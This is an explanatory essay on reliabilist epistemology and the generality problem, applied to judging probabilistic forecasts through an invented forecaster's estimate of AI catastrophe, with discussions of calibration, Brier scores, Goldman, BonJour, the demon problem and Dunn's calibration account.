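# Reliabilism and the generality problem in judging how a forecast was made

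## Judging a forecast by the way it was made

Reliabilism is a family of theories in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and belief. According to these theories, a belief is a good one to hold if the kind of process that produced it tends to lead to the truth. Any such theory faces the generality problem. The process behind a belief is always of many kinds at once, some much more reliable than others, and reliabilists have to specify which kind's reliability matters. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem with everyday examples, such as recognising a tree through a window, where the answer matters little in practice. It matters more for forecasts of events that can happen only once, because the forecaster's method may be all that anyone can judge.

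Mara, an invented forecaster, has a good record on geopolitical questions, such as whether a government will fall by June or whether two countries will sign a treaty this year. In 2026 she puts 10% on an AI catastrophe by 2100, meaning an event that AI causes and that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. She gets this figure by multiplying three probabilities. The first, 0.8, is the probability that societies will come to depend on AI systems that nobody can simply switch off. The second, 0.5, is the probability that, if this happens, some of these systems will act on a large scale against the intentions of the people responsible for them. The third, 0.25, is the probability that, if both of these things happen, the death toll will reach a tenth of humanity. The product, 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, is 0.1. The calculation is sound if each number after the first does assume the earlier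 steps and no other route to catastrophe is likely enough to count, but that leaves open whether 10% is a good forecast.

### What one outcome can show

Waiting until 2100 will not show whether Mara's forecast was good, because a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. She gave a 90% chance of no catastrophe by then. Either outcome is compatible with that, since events with a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, a survey of ways to test forecasters, similarly ask whether a forecast of a 25% chance of rain was in error if it rains. The philosopher Allen Stairs told a reader who had asked about a 99% election forecast that it does not follow from "very probably not" that the thing is false (Stairs (2016), in *Probability*).

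An outcome can still count for or against a forecast without refuting it. Suppose Mara puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and her rival, Tom, puts it at 1%. If no catastrophe comes, Mara gave that outcome a probability of 0.9 and Tom gave it 0.99, a ratio of 1.1 that slightly favours Tom. If a catastrophe does come, Mara gave it 0.1 and Tom gave it 0.01, a ratio of ten to one in Mara's favour. A single outcome is therefore some evidence about which forecast was closer to the truth, but the absence of a catastrophe is very weak evidence, and a catastrophe, which would be much stronger evidence, may leave nobody to learn from it.

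Foster and Vohra give a general reason to doubt that a cleverer test could do better. Suppose a rule passes or fails a forecaster after one outcome, and is fair in the sense that a forecaster who has the chances exactly right fails no more than 5% of the time. If Mara is right that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a rule that failed her whenever a catastrophe came would fail her 10% of the time, and one that failed her whenever none came would fail her 90% of the time. Both rates are too high, so a fair rule must pass her either way. It must also pass anyone else whose number lies between 5% and 95%, since any such number might be the correct one. The rule therefore passes people whose numbers are badly wrong, and can fail only forecasters who were nearly certain of one outcome and saw the other.

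After the 2016 US presidential election, people tried to judge the forecasts by the result. On the morning of the vote, Nate Silver's website FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 72% chance of winning, The Huffington Post gave her 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium 99%. When Donald Trump won, some forecasters blamed the polls, and at least one statistician declared that Silver had got it right again. Crane and Martin (2017) argued in *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* that nobody can judge an analysis by whether it "worked" in one instance, and that a judgment is useful only if someone can make it before the outcome is known. They proposed asking whether the data were relevant to the question, whether the model allowed for the ways the data might vary, and whether the conclusion followed under some clear interpretation of the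 numbers. The 2016 forecasts did poorly by these standards regardless of who won, partly because the models allowed too little for polling error and their makers never explained what a figure like 72% meant.

More outcomes would help, but surprisingly slowly. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long a skilled forecaster needs to pull ahead of a pundit who flips a coin. They assumed that the forecaster calls the winner correctly 75% of the time, and they made the task easier by treating elections as independent and skill as fixed. After one election, the forecaster has only a 37.5% chance of being ahead and a 12.5% chance of being behind; otherwise the two are level. It takes 24 elections, or 96 years, for the chance of being ahead to reach 95%. A forecaster who is right 55% of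 the time needs 559 elections. Berry (2024), in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia*, disputes this conclusion, arguing that other statistical methods give an answer in reasonable time and that forecasts which have survived many election cycles are likely to be informative. Presidential elections at least recur every four years, whereas a forecast for the year 2100 can be checked against only one outcome.

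Existential risk is thus about the worst subject for learning from results. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe it as a field of extreme stakes and slow feedback, and consider ordinary forecasting tournaments badly suited to it. Mara will probably be dead before her question closes. She also has little reason to fear a bad score, because nobody will be around to compute it.

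### The terms in which people grade forecasts

So people turn from the result to the reasoning, and ask whether Mara reached her number in a good way. That takes some vocabulary.

A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Mara's credence in an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 0.1. You can't tell from the number alone how much work or knowledge went into it, so you have to ask. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a blog post in favour of putting probabilities on one-off events, illustrates this by comparing a fair coin with an unknown device. Someone sorts the device's possible results into two bins and calls one of them "heads" without saying which. The chance of "heads" is 50% in both cases, though we know nearly everything relevant about the coin and nearly nothing about the device.

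A credence is *justified* when the person has a sound basis for holding it. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 100 out of a hat, gets 10, and adopts 10% as a forecast of AI catastrophe. This person has the same credence as Mara and will get the same score, but the credence is unjustified. Justification also depends on the forecaster's situation at the time. *Right for the wrong reasons*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, distinguishes two complaints that are easily confused. Forecasters can be faulted for handling badly what they knew when they made the forecast, or for failing to find out what a reasonable search would have turned up, but not for being unaware of the result.

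A *process token* is the unrepeatable chain of events that produced one belief or forecast. Mara's token is what went on in her head and on her notepad one afternoon in 2026. A *process type* is a repeatable kind of process to which a token belongs, such as "multiplying the estimated probabilities of several steps". Only a type can have a success rate, such as producing truth 80% of the time, as Goldman (1979) notes in *What Is Justified Belief?*, the paper that made reliabilism a leading theory of justification. Conee and Feldman (1998), who criticize reliabilism in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, similarly say that reliability is a kind of tendency, and that it is hard to see how a sequence of events that happens only once could have one. A type could be defined so narrowly that Mara's afternoon is its only instance, but Goldman observes that such a type is either completely reliable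 or completely unreliable if reliability is a matter of how often a process actually succeeds. The judge would then have to wait for the outcome of her forecast to know which it is.

A *track record* is the scored results of earlier forecasts of some stated type. Suppose Mara's covers 200 geopolitical questions, nearly all of which closed within a year. A track record can show *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If Mara gave 10% to 40 of those events and 4 of them happened, she was well calibrated at that level. Many experts are poorly calibrated. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied political and economic forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. The pessimists among his pundits gave bleak ten-year scenarios a 70% probability, but only 12% came about. The optimists gave rosy ones 65%, and only 15% came about. Nobody could have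 detected this mismatch from one scenario. Calibration in its plain sense also has no meaning for a forecast considered on its own, because a single event cannot happen 10% of the time.

The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Mara's forecast will score (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if there is no catastrophe and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if there is one. Someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, and *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) accordingly treats equal probabilities as the forecast to beat. Brier (1950), the meteorologist who devised the score, added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives figures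 twice as large. He tried it on ten forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. On the scale from 0 to 1, the forecasts scored 0.095, while a forecaster who knew the overall frequency in advance and said 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

The score on a single forecast mostly reflects luck, though over ten forecasts it begins to separate skill from its absence. In 2016 FiveThirtyEight's 72% for Clinton scored 0.52 and the Princeton group's 99% scored 0.98, so a forecast of 50% would have beaten both with 0.25. Had Clinton won, the Princeton group would have come first with 0.0001 and the 50% forecast last, even though the methods behind the forecasts would have been no better or worse.

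### Accuracy or evidence

To judge whether Mara reached her number in a good way, we need some idea of what makes a way good. A reliabilist such as Goldman holds that a good way is a process of a kind that tends to get things right. A rival view, *evidentialism*, does not consider that track record. *Evidentialism* (Feldman and Conee, 1985) holds that an attitude to a claim is justified for a person if and only if it fits the evidence the person has. In one of the paper's examples, our evidence makes it equally likely that the number of ducks in existence is odd or even, so we should suspend judgment. We can see this without knowing how well people have guessed about ducks in the past.

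The two answers often agree, since reasoning that respects the evidence usually does better than reasoning that ignores it. But they can differ. Suppose that Mara's 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25 all fit what she knows, but that people who multiply steps in this way nearly always end up too low, perhaps because they overlook other routes to the same result. Suppose also that nobody has noticed this tendency. The evidentialist would accept her 10%, but the reliabilist would object to it, even though Mara could not have known about the tendency. If someone noticed it and told her, it would become part of her evidence, and both would want her to reconsider.

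Each answer also gives whoever grades her a different task. An evidentialist can examine her reasons for the three numbers today, which is a great advantage. But people who examine such reasons carefully do not always come to agree. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and proven generalist forecasters debated threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's mind. Grimmer and colleagues have a similar worry about election forecasts. They think standards like transparency and sound theory are enough to rule out psychics and farm animals said to predict results, but seldom enough to decide between two serious methods.

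A reliabilist judges a forecast by how earlier forecasts turned out. This at least partly escapes Crane and Martin's objection to judging by results, because the results of earlier forecasts are available before the new outcome is. It is also how forecasters earn trust in practice. A post on Astral Codex Ten gives the example of Samotsvety Forecasting, a team that wins forecasting contests and sometimes consults for businesses. If the team gave a 17% chance that a president would be impeached, the post argues, the figure would deserve attention because things to which the team gives 17% happen about 17% of the time. The post also defends probabilities for AI catastrophe, while granting that people should hold these more lightly. But the team earned its record on questions that have been resolved, and whether that record is evidence for its forecasts about AI in 2100 depends on whether the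 two sorts of forecast count as the same type.

If a forecast's grade depends on the type of method that produced it, someone must say which type that is. Mara's forecast is one of her own, and those have done well. It is also a product of several estimated steps, a forecast about AI, a forecast more than seventy years ahead and a forecast of disaster. Tetlock's pessimists did badly with forecasts of disaster even at ten years, and some of these types have no track record at all. All of these descriptions are true of the same afternoon's work, and nothing about that work shows which one matters. Conee and Feldman ask of beliefs in general, "which type has to be sufficiently reliable?" Until a reliabilist can answer that for Mara, her 10% gets a separate grade for each type that has a track record.

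## Process reliabilism: good reasoning as reasoning that tends to reach the truth

Even if everyone agreed on which type of method Mara used, a reliabilist would still have to explain how the reliability of that type can justify one particular belief. Goldman gave the standard explanation in 1979 with *process reliabilism*, which holds that a belief's justification depends on how reliable the type of process that caused it is.

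Goldman arrived at this theory by finding counterexamples to earlier ones. According to one, a belief is justified when the believer cannot doubt it. Goldman points out that during Watergate the aura of the presidency may have left some people unable to doubt Nixon's word even after the most damaging evidence was out, yet they were not justified in believing him. According to another, a belief is justified when holding it guarantees its truth. Goldman's counterexample is Humperdink, a logic student whose fraudulent teacher has told him that any statement made up of forty or more alternatives joined by "or" is very probably true. Humperdink believes a statement of this kind because of the rule. One of the alternatives happens to be "I exist", so nobody could believe the statement and be wrong, but Humperdink has not noticed this and his belief is unjustified. In both cases the belief is unjustified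 because of what caused it, which the older theories ignored.

Goldman compared the processes that cause beliefs. Those that produce unjustified beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning and hasty generalization, often lead to error, while those that produce justified beliefs, such as perception, memory, introspection and good reasoning, mostly lead to the truth. Degrees of justification follow the same pattern. Someone who had a good look at a mountain goat from thirty yards is better justified in believing that it was one than someone who glimpsed it from far off, and is also less likely to be mistaken.

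### The two clauses

Under one clause of the theory, a belief that is not inferred from other beliefs is justified if it comes from a reliable process. If Mara looks out of the window and believes that it is raining, her belief is justified because eyesight is reliable about such things. She does not need to have an argument for it or to know that her eyesight is reliable.

Forecasts are seldom like that, since people infer them from other beliefs. Even the best reasoning will lead to falsehoods if it starts from them, so Goldman requires only that an inference be *conditionally reliable*, meaning that it tends to give true outputs when its inputs are true. According to his second clause, an inferred belief is justified if the inference is conditionally reliable and its input beliefs are justified. Those beliefs may rest on further inferences, but the chain has to start from beliefs that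 satisfy the first clause.

Mara's multiplication is clearly conditionally reliable. If we treat her three numbers as beliefs about the chances, and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25 are all correct, then 0.1 is correct too (assuming, as before, that we count no other route to catastrophe). But suppose she took the 0.25 from a thriller, and the correct figure is 0.05. Then the product should have been 0.02, so her forecast is five times too high even though her arithmetic is correct. By the second clause, her 10% is unjustified because her belief in the 0.25 is unjustified. Her forecast would be unjustified even if the thriller's figure happened to be correct.

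Mara could also make a mistake in the inference itself. Her second number is the probability that AI systems act against people's intentions on a large scale, given that societies have come to depend on AI. She might instead have used the overall probability, which includes cases where societies do not depend on AI. If the chance is 0.5 where societies depend on AI and 0.1 where they do not, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.42. Multiplying 0.8 × 0.42 × 0.25 gives 0.084. This answer would be wrong even though every input was a correct probability of something, so better estimates would not fix it.

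A grader can therefore mark Mara's inference and her inputs separately. Goldman sees some appeal in calling a conclusion justified when a person reasons soundly from a stock of beliefs, some of them unjustified, because the person did as well as anyone could have from that starting point. He calls this more lenient standard "Terminal-Phase Reliabilism" and thinks it has less to do with knowledge, which requires the whole history of a belief to be sound. Mara's multiplication looks like the most rigorous part of her forecast on paper, but it is only the terminal phase.

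Goldman discusses in a note how a long chain of reasoning can be unreliable even though each step is reliable. If every step has an independent 90% chance of being right, a five-step argument has a 59% chance of containing no mistake, and a ten-step argument only 35%. Yet the two clauses could count the conclusion of the longer argument as justified. Goldman replies that he is describing the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without thinking about this problem, and that it might be possible to strengthen the clauses for other purposes. Grading forecasts is one such purpose. Mara multiplied only three numbers, but she may have reached each of them by a long argument.

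Goldman does not say exactly how reliable a process has to be. It need not be perfect, since justified beliefs can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the threshold above 50%, presumably well above. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and Its Rivals*, compares "justified" with "tall" and "expensive", words that also have no exact cut-off.

Goldman is stricter about which terms a theory may use to explain justification. He bars epistemic terms, such as "knows", "has good grounds" and "shows that", and allows others, such as "believes", "is true" and "causes". His model is utilitarianism, which explains right action in terms of happiness, without using moral words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* explains why he makes this restriction. If someone tells us that a belief is justified when the believer has good reasons,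 we will want to know what makes reasons good, which is close to the question we started with. Defending Mara's method as careful or well informed raises the same problem. Reliability avoids this problem because in principle we can count how often a process has led to the truth without first agreeing on what careful reasoning is.

### Whether reliability makes reasoning good

Reliabilism is the view that reliability is what makes reasoning good, as running fast is what makes someone a good sprinter. People who praise a method for its reliability may mean this, or they may mean only that reliability goes along with good reasoning, or that it is evidence of good reasoning, as full tables are some evidence of a good kitchen. Someone could use track records to find careful forecasters and still think that their reasoning is good because it is careful.

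Goldman's lists of good and bad processes mainly show that reliability and good reasoning go together. Beddor points out that evidentialists can explain the same lists. Perception and memory usually produce beliefs that fit the believer's evidence, while wishful thinking and guesswork usually do not, so we may be responding to the evidence when we call some of these beliefs justified.

Reliabilists also have a more theoretical argument. We want our beliefs to be both true and justified, and it would be odd if these two wishes were unrelated. If reliabilism is correct, they are closely related, because justified beliefs are the ones people form in ways that tend to reach the truth. Evidentialists can reply that a belief that fits the evidence is likely to be true given that evidence. Beddor answers that this depends on what "likely" means. Suppose it refers to the believer's own credences,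 however strange. A man who starts out certain that space invaders are among us, and that tin hats protect us from them, will stay certain unless an observation strictly rules the idea out. Short of that, any evidence would support his belief, which is absurd. An evidentialist can insist on reasonable credences instead, but "reasonable" is one of the epistemic terms that Goldman wanted to explain. Beddor thinks evidentialists might solve this problem by borrowing from reliabilism.

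To test whether reliability makes reasoning good, we need cases where reliability and good evidence don't occur together. In one of the two best-known cases, a believer is reliable but has no evidence, and in the other, believers have good evidence but are unreliable.

### A hunch that keeps coming true

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour described an imaginary man, Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of such powers, or his having one. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York, without any accompanying image or feeling. BonJour judges that Norman is not justified in believing this, yet Norman seems to satisfy Goldman's first clause.

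In a forecasting version, Ivo does not follow politics, but now and then he becomes convinced that some government is about to fall, and nine times out of ten it does. Neither he nor anyone else has ever kept count. This morning he became convinced that another government will fall. His hunches are reliable, but most of us would say that he isn't justified in being so sure.

It matters that Ivo does not know his record. If he had tracked these convictions for ten years, he would know that nine in ten had come true, and that evidence would justify him in inferring that this one probably will too. Goldman says the same even of wishful thinking, in an imaginary world where it works and people have learned this from experience. Norman's case is therefore an objection to the view that a method's reliability is enough for justification before anyone has checked it, but not to trusting an unexplained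 method with a known track record.

Feldman and Conee explain the case by saying that Norman has no evidence for his belief. When people see a book, they have a visual experience, and a lifetime of other experience confirms that such experiences usually come from books. They also learned this as children from adults they had reason to trust. Neither Norman nor Ivo has any such evidence. Feldman and Conee grant that the reliability of the process is a significant fact about Norman's belief and might earn it a favourable label such as "objectively probable", but they deny that reliability gives him a good basis for holding the belief.

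Goldman later developed a reply called approved-list reliabilism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of it, people first form opinions about which processes work in the actual world, and so build up mental lists of approved and disapproved processes. They then judge a belief by which list its process is on, or which listed process it most resembles. Clairvoyance resembles extrasensory perception, which most people disapprove of, so they call Norman unjustified even when he is clearly reliable in the story. They would judge Ivo's hunches the same way. This may well be how people reach these verdicts, but it is a poor defence of the claim that reliability makes reasoning good. The verdict now depends on what the judges believe about reliability, so judges with an outdated list would condemn a new method that works.

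Another reply keeps closer to Goldman's original theory. His 1979 paper describes Jones, whose parents tell him, falsely but convincingly, that nearly all his memories of being seven are mistaken. Jones still trusts the memories. They are genuine and memory is reliable, but he is not justified, because he has ignored good evidence against them. Goldman therefore added that a belief is not justified if the person had another reliable process available, such as thinking through the evidence they already had, that would have led them to give up the belief. Ivo seems to fail this condition, since he knows that most people's hunches about politics are worth little and would have lost his conviction if he had thought about it. The reply works less well for Norman, because BonJour specified that Norman has no evidence either way about clairvoyance, so it is unclear what he ought to have thought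 about.

### A careful forecaster in a world that misleads

The opposite case is known as the new evil demon problem. In *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, Lehrer and Cohen (1983) ask us to imagine that, unknown to us, a powerful demon or a malevolent scientist has made our perception, memory and inference unreliable. Our experiences and reasoning would be the same as without the demon, but if justification depends on reliability, our beliefs would be unjustified. Lehrer and Cohen find this unacceptable because they take justification to be a judgment of how well people have pursued the truth, and we would have pursued it just as well under the demon.

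Imagine that Mara has a double in a world where someone has falsified the archives. Every account there of past wars, treaties and accidents is plausible, but most are wrong. The double reads what Mara reads, weighs the precedents as carefully and arrives at the same numbers. Her forecasts usually fail, but someone also falsifies the reports of their outcomes, so she never learns this. Her neighbour takes his forecasts from a horoscope and does equally badly. If we judge a method only by how often it succeeds in the world where people use it, the double and her neighbour get the same grade, which seems wrong.

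Some reliabilists answer by changing the *range of situations*, the actual and possible cases over which they measure a type's reliability. They count only how a process performs in normal conditions. The double's method does well where the archives are accurate, so her forecasts can be justified even though they fail. It is difficult to say which conditions are normal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that this needs more work. For eyesight, daylight and short distances are a reasonable start. Normal conditions are much harder to specify for forecasting the effects of an unprecedented technology, and until someone specifies them, this reply leaves open whether Mara herself is working in them.

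Goldman considered measuring reliability in our world, wherever the believer lives. Mara's double would then be justified, because her sort of reasoning works here. But Lehrer and Cohen asked us to suppose that the demon is deceiving *us*. Our own careful reasoning would then be unreliable in our world, and the proposal would again count it as unjustified. Goldman noticed a similar problem with a benevolent demon who has done nothing so far but will soon start making people's wishes come true. Wishful thinking would then be reliable in our world in the long run, yet few people would want to call it justified. He concluded that our beliefs about reliability explain our judgments about justification, which is close to approved-list reliabilism. That theory counts the double as justified, since careful comparison with precedents is on most people's approved list.

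Other philosophers accept that the double is unjustified, and try to make this easier to believe by adding that she is blameless. Beddor illustrates the idea with a driver whose speedometer has just broken. It reads 59 miles per hour, but the car is doing 61 and the limit is 60. The driver has broken the limit but has a good excuse. Similarly, the double has broken a rule against forming beliefs unreliably, but nobody could blame her. This reply leaves reliabilism intact, but blamelessness is a low standard. Feldman and Conee describe a man who believes, without evidence, that people are spying on him, because he has an uncontrollable desire for attention. He is not to blame for his belief, but it is still a bad one, and the double's forecasts seem better than his belief.

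Conditional reliability might explain why they seem better. The epistemologist Jack Lyons has suggested that a demon's victims deserve some credit because many of their inferences would lead to truth if the inputs were true. This applies to the double but not to her neighbour, whose horoscope would not help him even in a world without a demon. Beddor objects that this sort of credit is too easy to earn. Someone who believes that the moon is made of cheese and that cats are better than dogs can join the two beliefs with "and". The inference is perfectly conditionally reliable, but the conclusion is as silly as the beliefs it joins. The double's inputs differ in that a sensible person with her evidence would accept them, but this reply appeals to evidence, as the evidentialist does.

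Lehrer and Cohen hold that the double has *personal justification* but not *verific justification*. A belief has personal justification if it is probable given everything the person accepts, including what she accepts about her own reliability. It has verific justification only if it would still be probable once all the errors were removed from what she accepts. Someone deciding whether to act on the double's forecasts would need them to have verific justification, while someone deciding whether to hire her in a world with accurate archives would care more about how well she reasons from the information she has.

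Since reliability seems not to be enough in Norman's case, some philosophers now combine the two theories. On one version, a belief is justified only if the person's total evidence supports it and a reliable process produced it. Norman's and Ivo's beliefs are then unjustified, as expected, because neither has supporting evidence. The double's evidence does support her beliefs, but they still count as unjustified if we measure reliability in her own world, so a combined theory still needs an answer to the demon.

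### One bad belief for many good ones

If reliabilists care about true belief, they may seem bound to approve of a bad belief that leads to many true ones. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, argues against theories that derive what we ought to believe from the value of states such as having true beliefs. He compares them with ethical theories that permit implausible trade-offs. In a standard example from the philosopher Roderick Firth, a sick scientist believes, against his evidence, that he will recover. The belief helps him recover, and he goes on to make discoveries. His belief was unjustified when he formed it, even though it led to many true beliefs.

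Mara could do something similar. Suppose she talks herself into believing there is a 60% chance of AI catastrophe, against her evidence, because confident people attract funding. The funding then pays for a project that produces a thousand accurate forecasts on other questions.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn (2020), in *Why No True Reliabilist Should Endorse Reliabilism*, explain why a reliabilist need not approve. Reliabilists judge a belief by the process that produced it, and they judge that process only by the beliefs it produces directly. When someone looks for a book on a shelf, reliabilists consider how often looking at shelves leads to true beliefs about where books are, not what the person later learns from the book. Talking oneself into a belief against the evidence is an unreliable type of process, so Mara's 60% is unjustified however many good forecasts it leads to.

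But Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn think this reply leaves reliabilists with a dilemma. They give the example of people who adopt their political group's view of climate change. This process cannot be reliable in general, because different groups hold contradictory views. Yet appealing to group loyalty, for instance by having experts whom deniers regard as their own present the science, may be the only practical way to bring deniers to the truth. Someone who wants more true beliefs should welcome this. But a reliabilist who thinks people should not hold unjustified beliefs must object to the resulting beliefs, and then explain why justification should get in the way of truth if it is valuable only as a means to truth. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn recommend replacing reliabilism with a form of epistemic utilitarianism, in which the aim is simply to promote true belief.

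The dilemma depends on inferring "people should not hold it" from "this belief is unjustified", and reliabilists could reject that inference. Feldman and Conee do something similar in defending evidentialism. They count the sick scientist's belief as unjustified, but they do not advise him against adopting it, and they grant that it may do some good, even for the sake of knowledge. A reliabilist could likewise use "justified" to describe how a belief came about, and treat which beliefs to encourage as a separate question. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn would ask why anyone should then care whether a belief is justified. In forecasting there is at least a practical reason. People who come across Mara's 60% want to know how far to trust that number, and the thousand good forecasts it led to do not make it more accurate.

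## What reliability means when a method produces probabilities

Goldman measures the reliability of a process by the share of its beliefs that are true. This measure does not work for Mara's method, because it produces credences. Her 10% credence in an AI catastrophe by 2100 would not be made true or false by whether the catastrophe happens. Reliabilists who want to grade forecasts therefore need another measure of success.

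The smallest change would be to check the claims instead of the credences, and to call a process reliable if most of the claims to which it gives more than 50% are true. Tang (2016) gives a counterexample in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*. Suppose we know that it rains on 90% of days in our city, but we put only 51% on rain for each day of the coming month, and it happens to rain every day. All our claims were true, yet our credences were plainly too low. Counting true claims leaves out how high the credences were, which is what we want to assess in a forecast.

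We could instead treat a credence as a belief about an objective chance, as we did earlier with Mara's three inputs. A process would then be reliable if its credences were usually close to the chances. Tang objects with the case of Jack, who 60% of the time says something he knows is true and otherwise says something he knows is false. Suppose everything he talks about is already settled, so each claim has a chance of 1 or 0. If all we know about a claim is that Jack made it, our credence should be 60%, although that is never close to the chance. Forecasts may face the same problem. On some views of chance, if the universe is deterministic, the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is already 0 or 1, so no credence in between matches it.

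### Average accuracy

The Brier score seems to be a ready-made measure of reliability, since it compares credences with outcomes and doesn't require objective chances. We could say that a process is more reliable the lower its average Brier score.

Squaring the gap between credence and outcome matters because the unsquared gap would reward exaggeration. Suppose someone thinks each of a set of claims is 70% likely. If they say 70%, they expect an average gap of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42, but if they say 100%, they expect only 0.30. With squared gaps, they expect 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%, so they have no reason to exaggerate. A score is *strictly proper* if people always expect to do best on it by giving their real credence. The Brier score and many others are strictly proper.

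Dunn (2015), in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, argues that even a strictly proper score is the wrong measure of reliability. In his birdwatching example, a blue patch in a tree is a blue jay 95% of the time, because few other things in trees are blue. A red patch is a cardinal only 70% of the time, because it may be a cluster of berries. Let us call the birdwatchers Anna, Bela and Carl. Anna puts 95% on a jay whenever she sees a blue patch, and Bela puts 70% on a cardinal whenever he sees a red one. Carl also looks for jays, but puts only 60% on a jay when he sees a blue patch.

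| Birdwatcher | Credence | How often the bird is there | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (jays) | 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |
| Bela (cardinals) | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Carl (jays) | 60% | 95% | 0.17 |

Carl has a better score than Bela, even though Bela's credence is the best anyone could base on a red patch and Carl's is far too low for a blue one. If reliability makes credences justified, and a low average Brier score makes a process reliable, then Carl's credences are better justified than Bela's, which Dunn finds absurd.

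A little algebra explains the result. If a process always gives credence *x*, and a share *p* of the claims are true, the average Brier score is

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The term (*x* − *p*)² measures how far the credence is from the frequency. It is 0 for Anna and Bela and 0.1225 for Carl. The term *p*(1 − *p*) does not depend on the credence. It is 0.0475 for blue patches and 0.21 for red ones, so Bela does worse than Carl only because berries are red. For the same reason, when two forecasters have answered different questions, comparing their Brier scores partly compares the questions.

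Dunn argues that credences have an advantage over plain belief because they let people respond to weak evidence by being less confident, as Bela did. People who can only believe or disbelieve a claim can show that their evidence is weak only by suspending judgment. Dunn's point is a reply to the possible objection that Bela is just badly placed, like a person trying to recognise a face in the dark, and that badly placed people have few justified beliefs. Tang similarly argues that someone who sees the silhouette of what may be a horse can be perfectly justified in a middling credence that it is one, though only credences of 0 and 1 can get a perfect Brier score. He compares this with decisions, where the most rational choice is the one with the best expected result, even if it doesn't turn out best.

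### Calibration over nearby cases

Dunn concludes that reliability is calibration. When we deal only with belief and disbelief, a process that gathers many truths is also well calibrated, so nobody had to choose which of the two reliability meant. With credences, a process can have one property without the other. Dunn credits the calibration view to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. In an essay published posthumously in 1931, Ramsey proposed that we praise or blame a habit of thought according to how close the degree of belief it produces is to the proportion of cases in which the habit leads to truth.

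To find out how reliable a process is on this account, we collect all the claims to which it gives a credence, both in fact and in nearby possible situations. We sort them into groups that received the same credence. For each group, we square the difference between that credence and the share of the claims that are true. Then we average the results, giving larger groups more weight:

*C* = Σ (*nⱼ*/*N*)(*rⱼ* − *bⱼ*)²

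Here *N* is the total number of claims, *nⱼ* is the number that received credence *bⱼ*, and *rⱼ* is the share of those that are true. A perfectly reliable process has a *C* of 0. Anna and Bela both score 0 and Carl scores 0.1225, so the ranking is now correct.

The range of situations has to include possible cases because a process can succeed by luck. Dunn imagines a professor who alternates between lying and telling the truth to the students who question him each day, starting with a lie. One student has always happened to arrive at an even-numbered place in the queue, so everything she has learned from him is true, but we would still not call her way of forming beliefs reliable. To assess it, we keep the process and the professor's habit fixed and vary her place in the queue, which was an accident. Dunn admits that it is hard to say in general how far to let things vary. Mara's track record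 on her 200 geopolitical questions is likewise evidence of her reliability rather than the reliability itself. If the questions happened to fall in a quiet period when nearly every government survived, her credences might have matched the frequencies by accident.

Including possible cases also helps with an objection that Goldman raised in 1986. If 70% of the claims a person has considered are true, that person could become perfectly calibrated by giving each one a probability of 70%. Dunn replies that the 70% is normally an accident of which claims the person has considered, so the match would disappear in nearby cases. He accepts one exception. If people consider the negation of every claim they consider, exactly half of the claims are true in any situation, so they can be perfectly calibrated by giving 50% to everything. Dunn compares them to someone who has plenty wrong with him but isn't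 unreliable, because when he sees a tiger running towards him, he believes only that there either is or isn't one.

### Forecasts that are calibrated but uninformative

This exception is a sign of a larger weakness in calibration as a measure of reliability. Suppose two forecasters, Nora and Paul, answer the same 100 questions, and 30 of the events happen. Nora says 30% every time. Paul says 60% on 40 questions, and 24 of those events happen. He says 10% on the other 60, and 6 of those happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, because each probability they gave matches the share of those events that happened. But Paul has told us much more about which events to expect.

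The Brier score reflects this difference. Nora's squared gaps are 0.49 for each of the 30 events that happen and 0.09 for each of the 70 that do not, so her average is 0.21. When Paul says 60%, his squared gaps are 0.16 for each of the 24 events that happen and 0.36 for each of the 16 that do not. When he says 10%, they are 0.81 for each of the 6 events that happen and 0.01 for each of the 54 that do not. His average over all 100 questions is 0.15.

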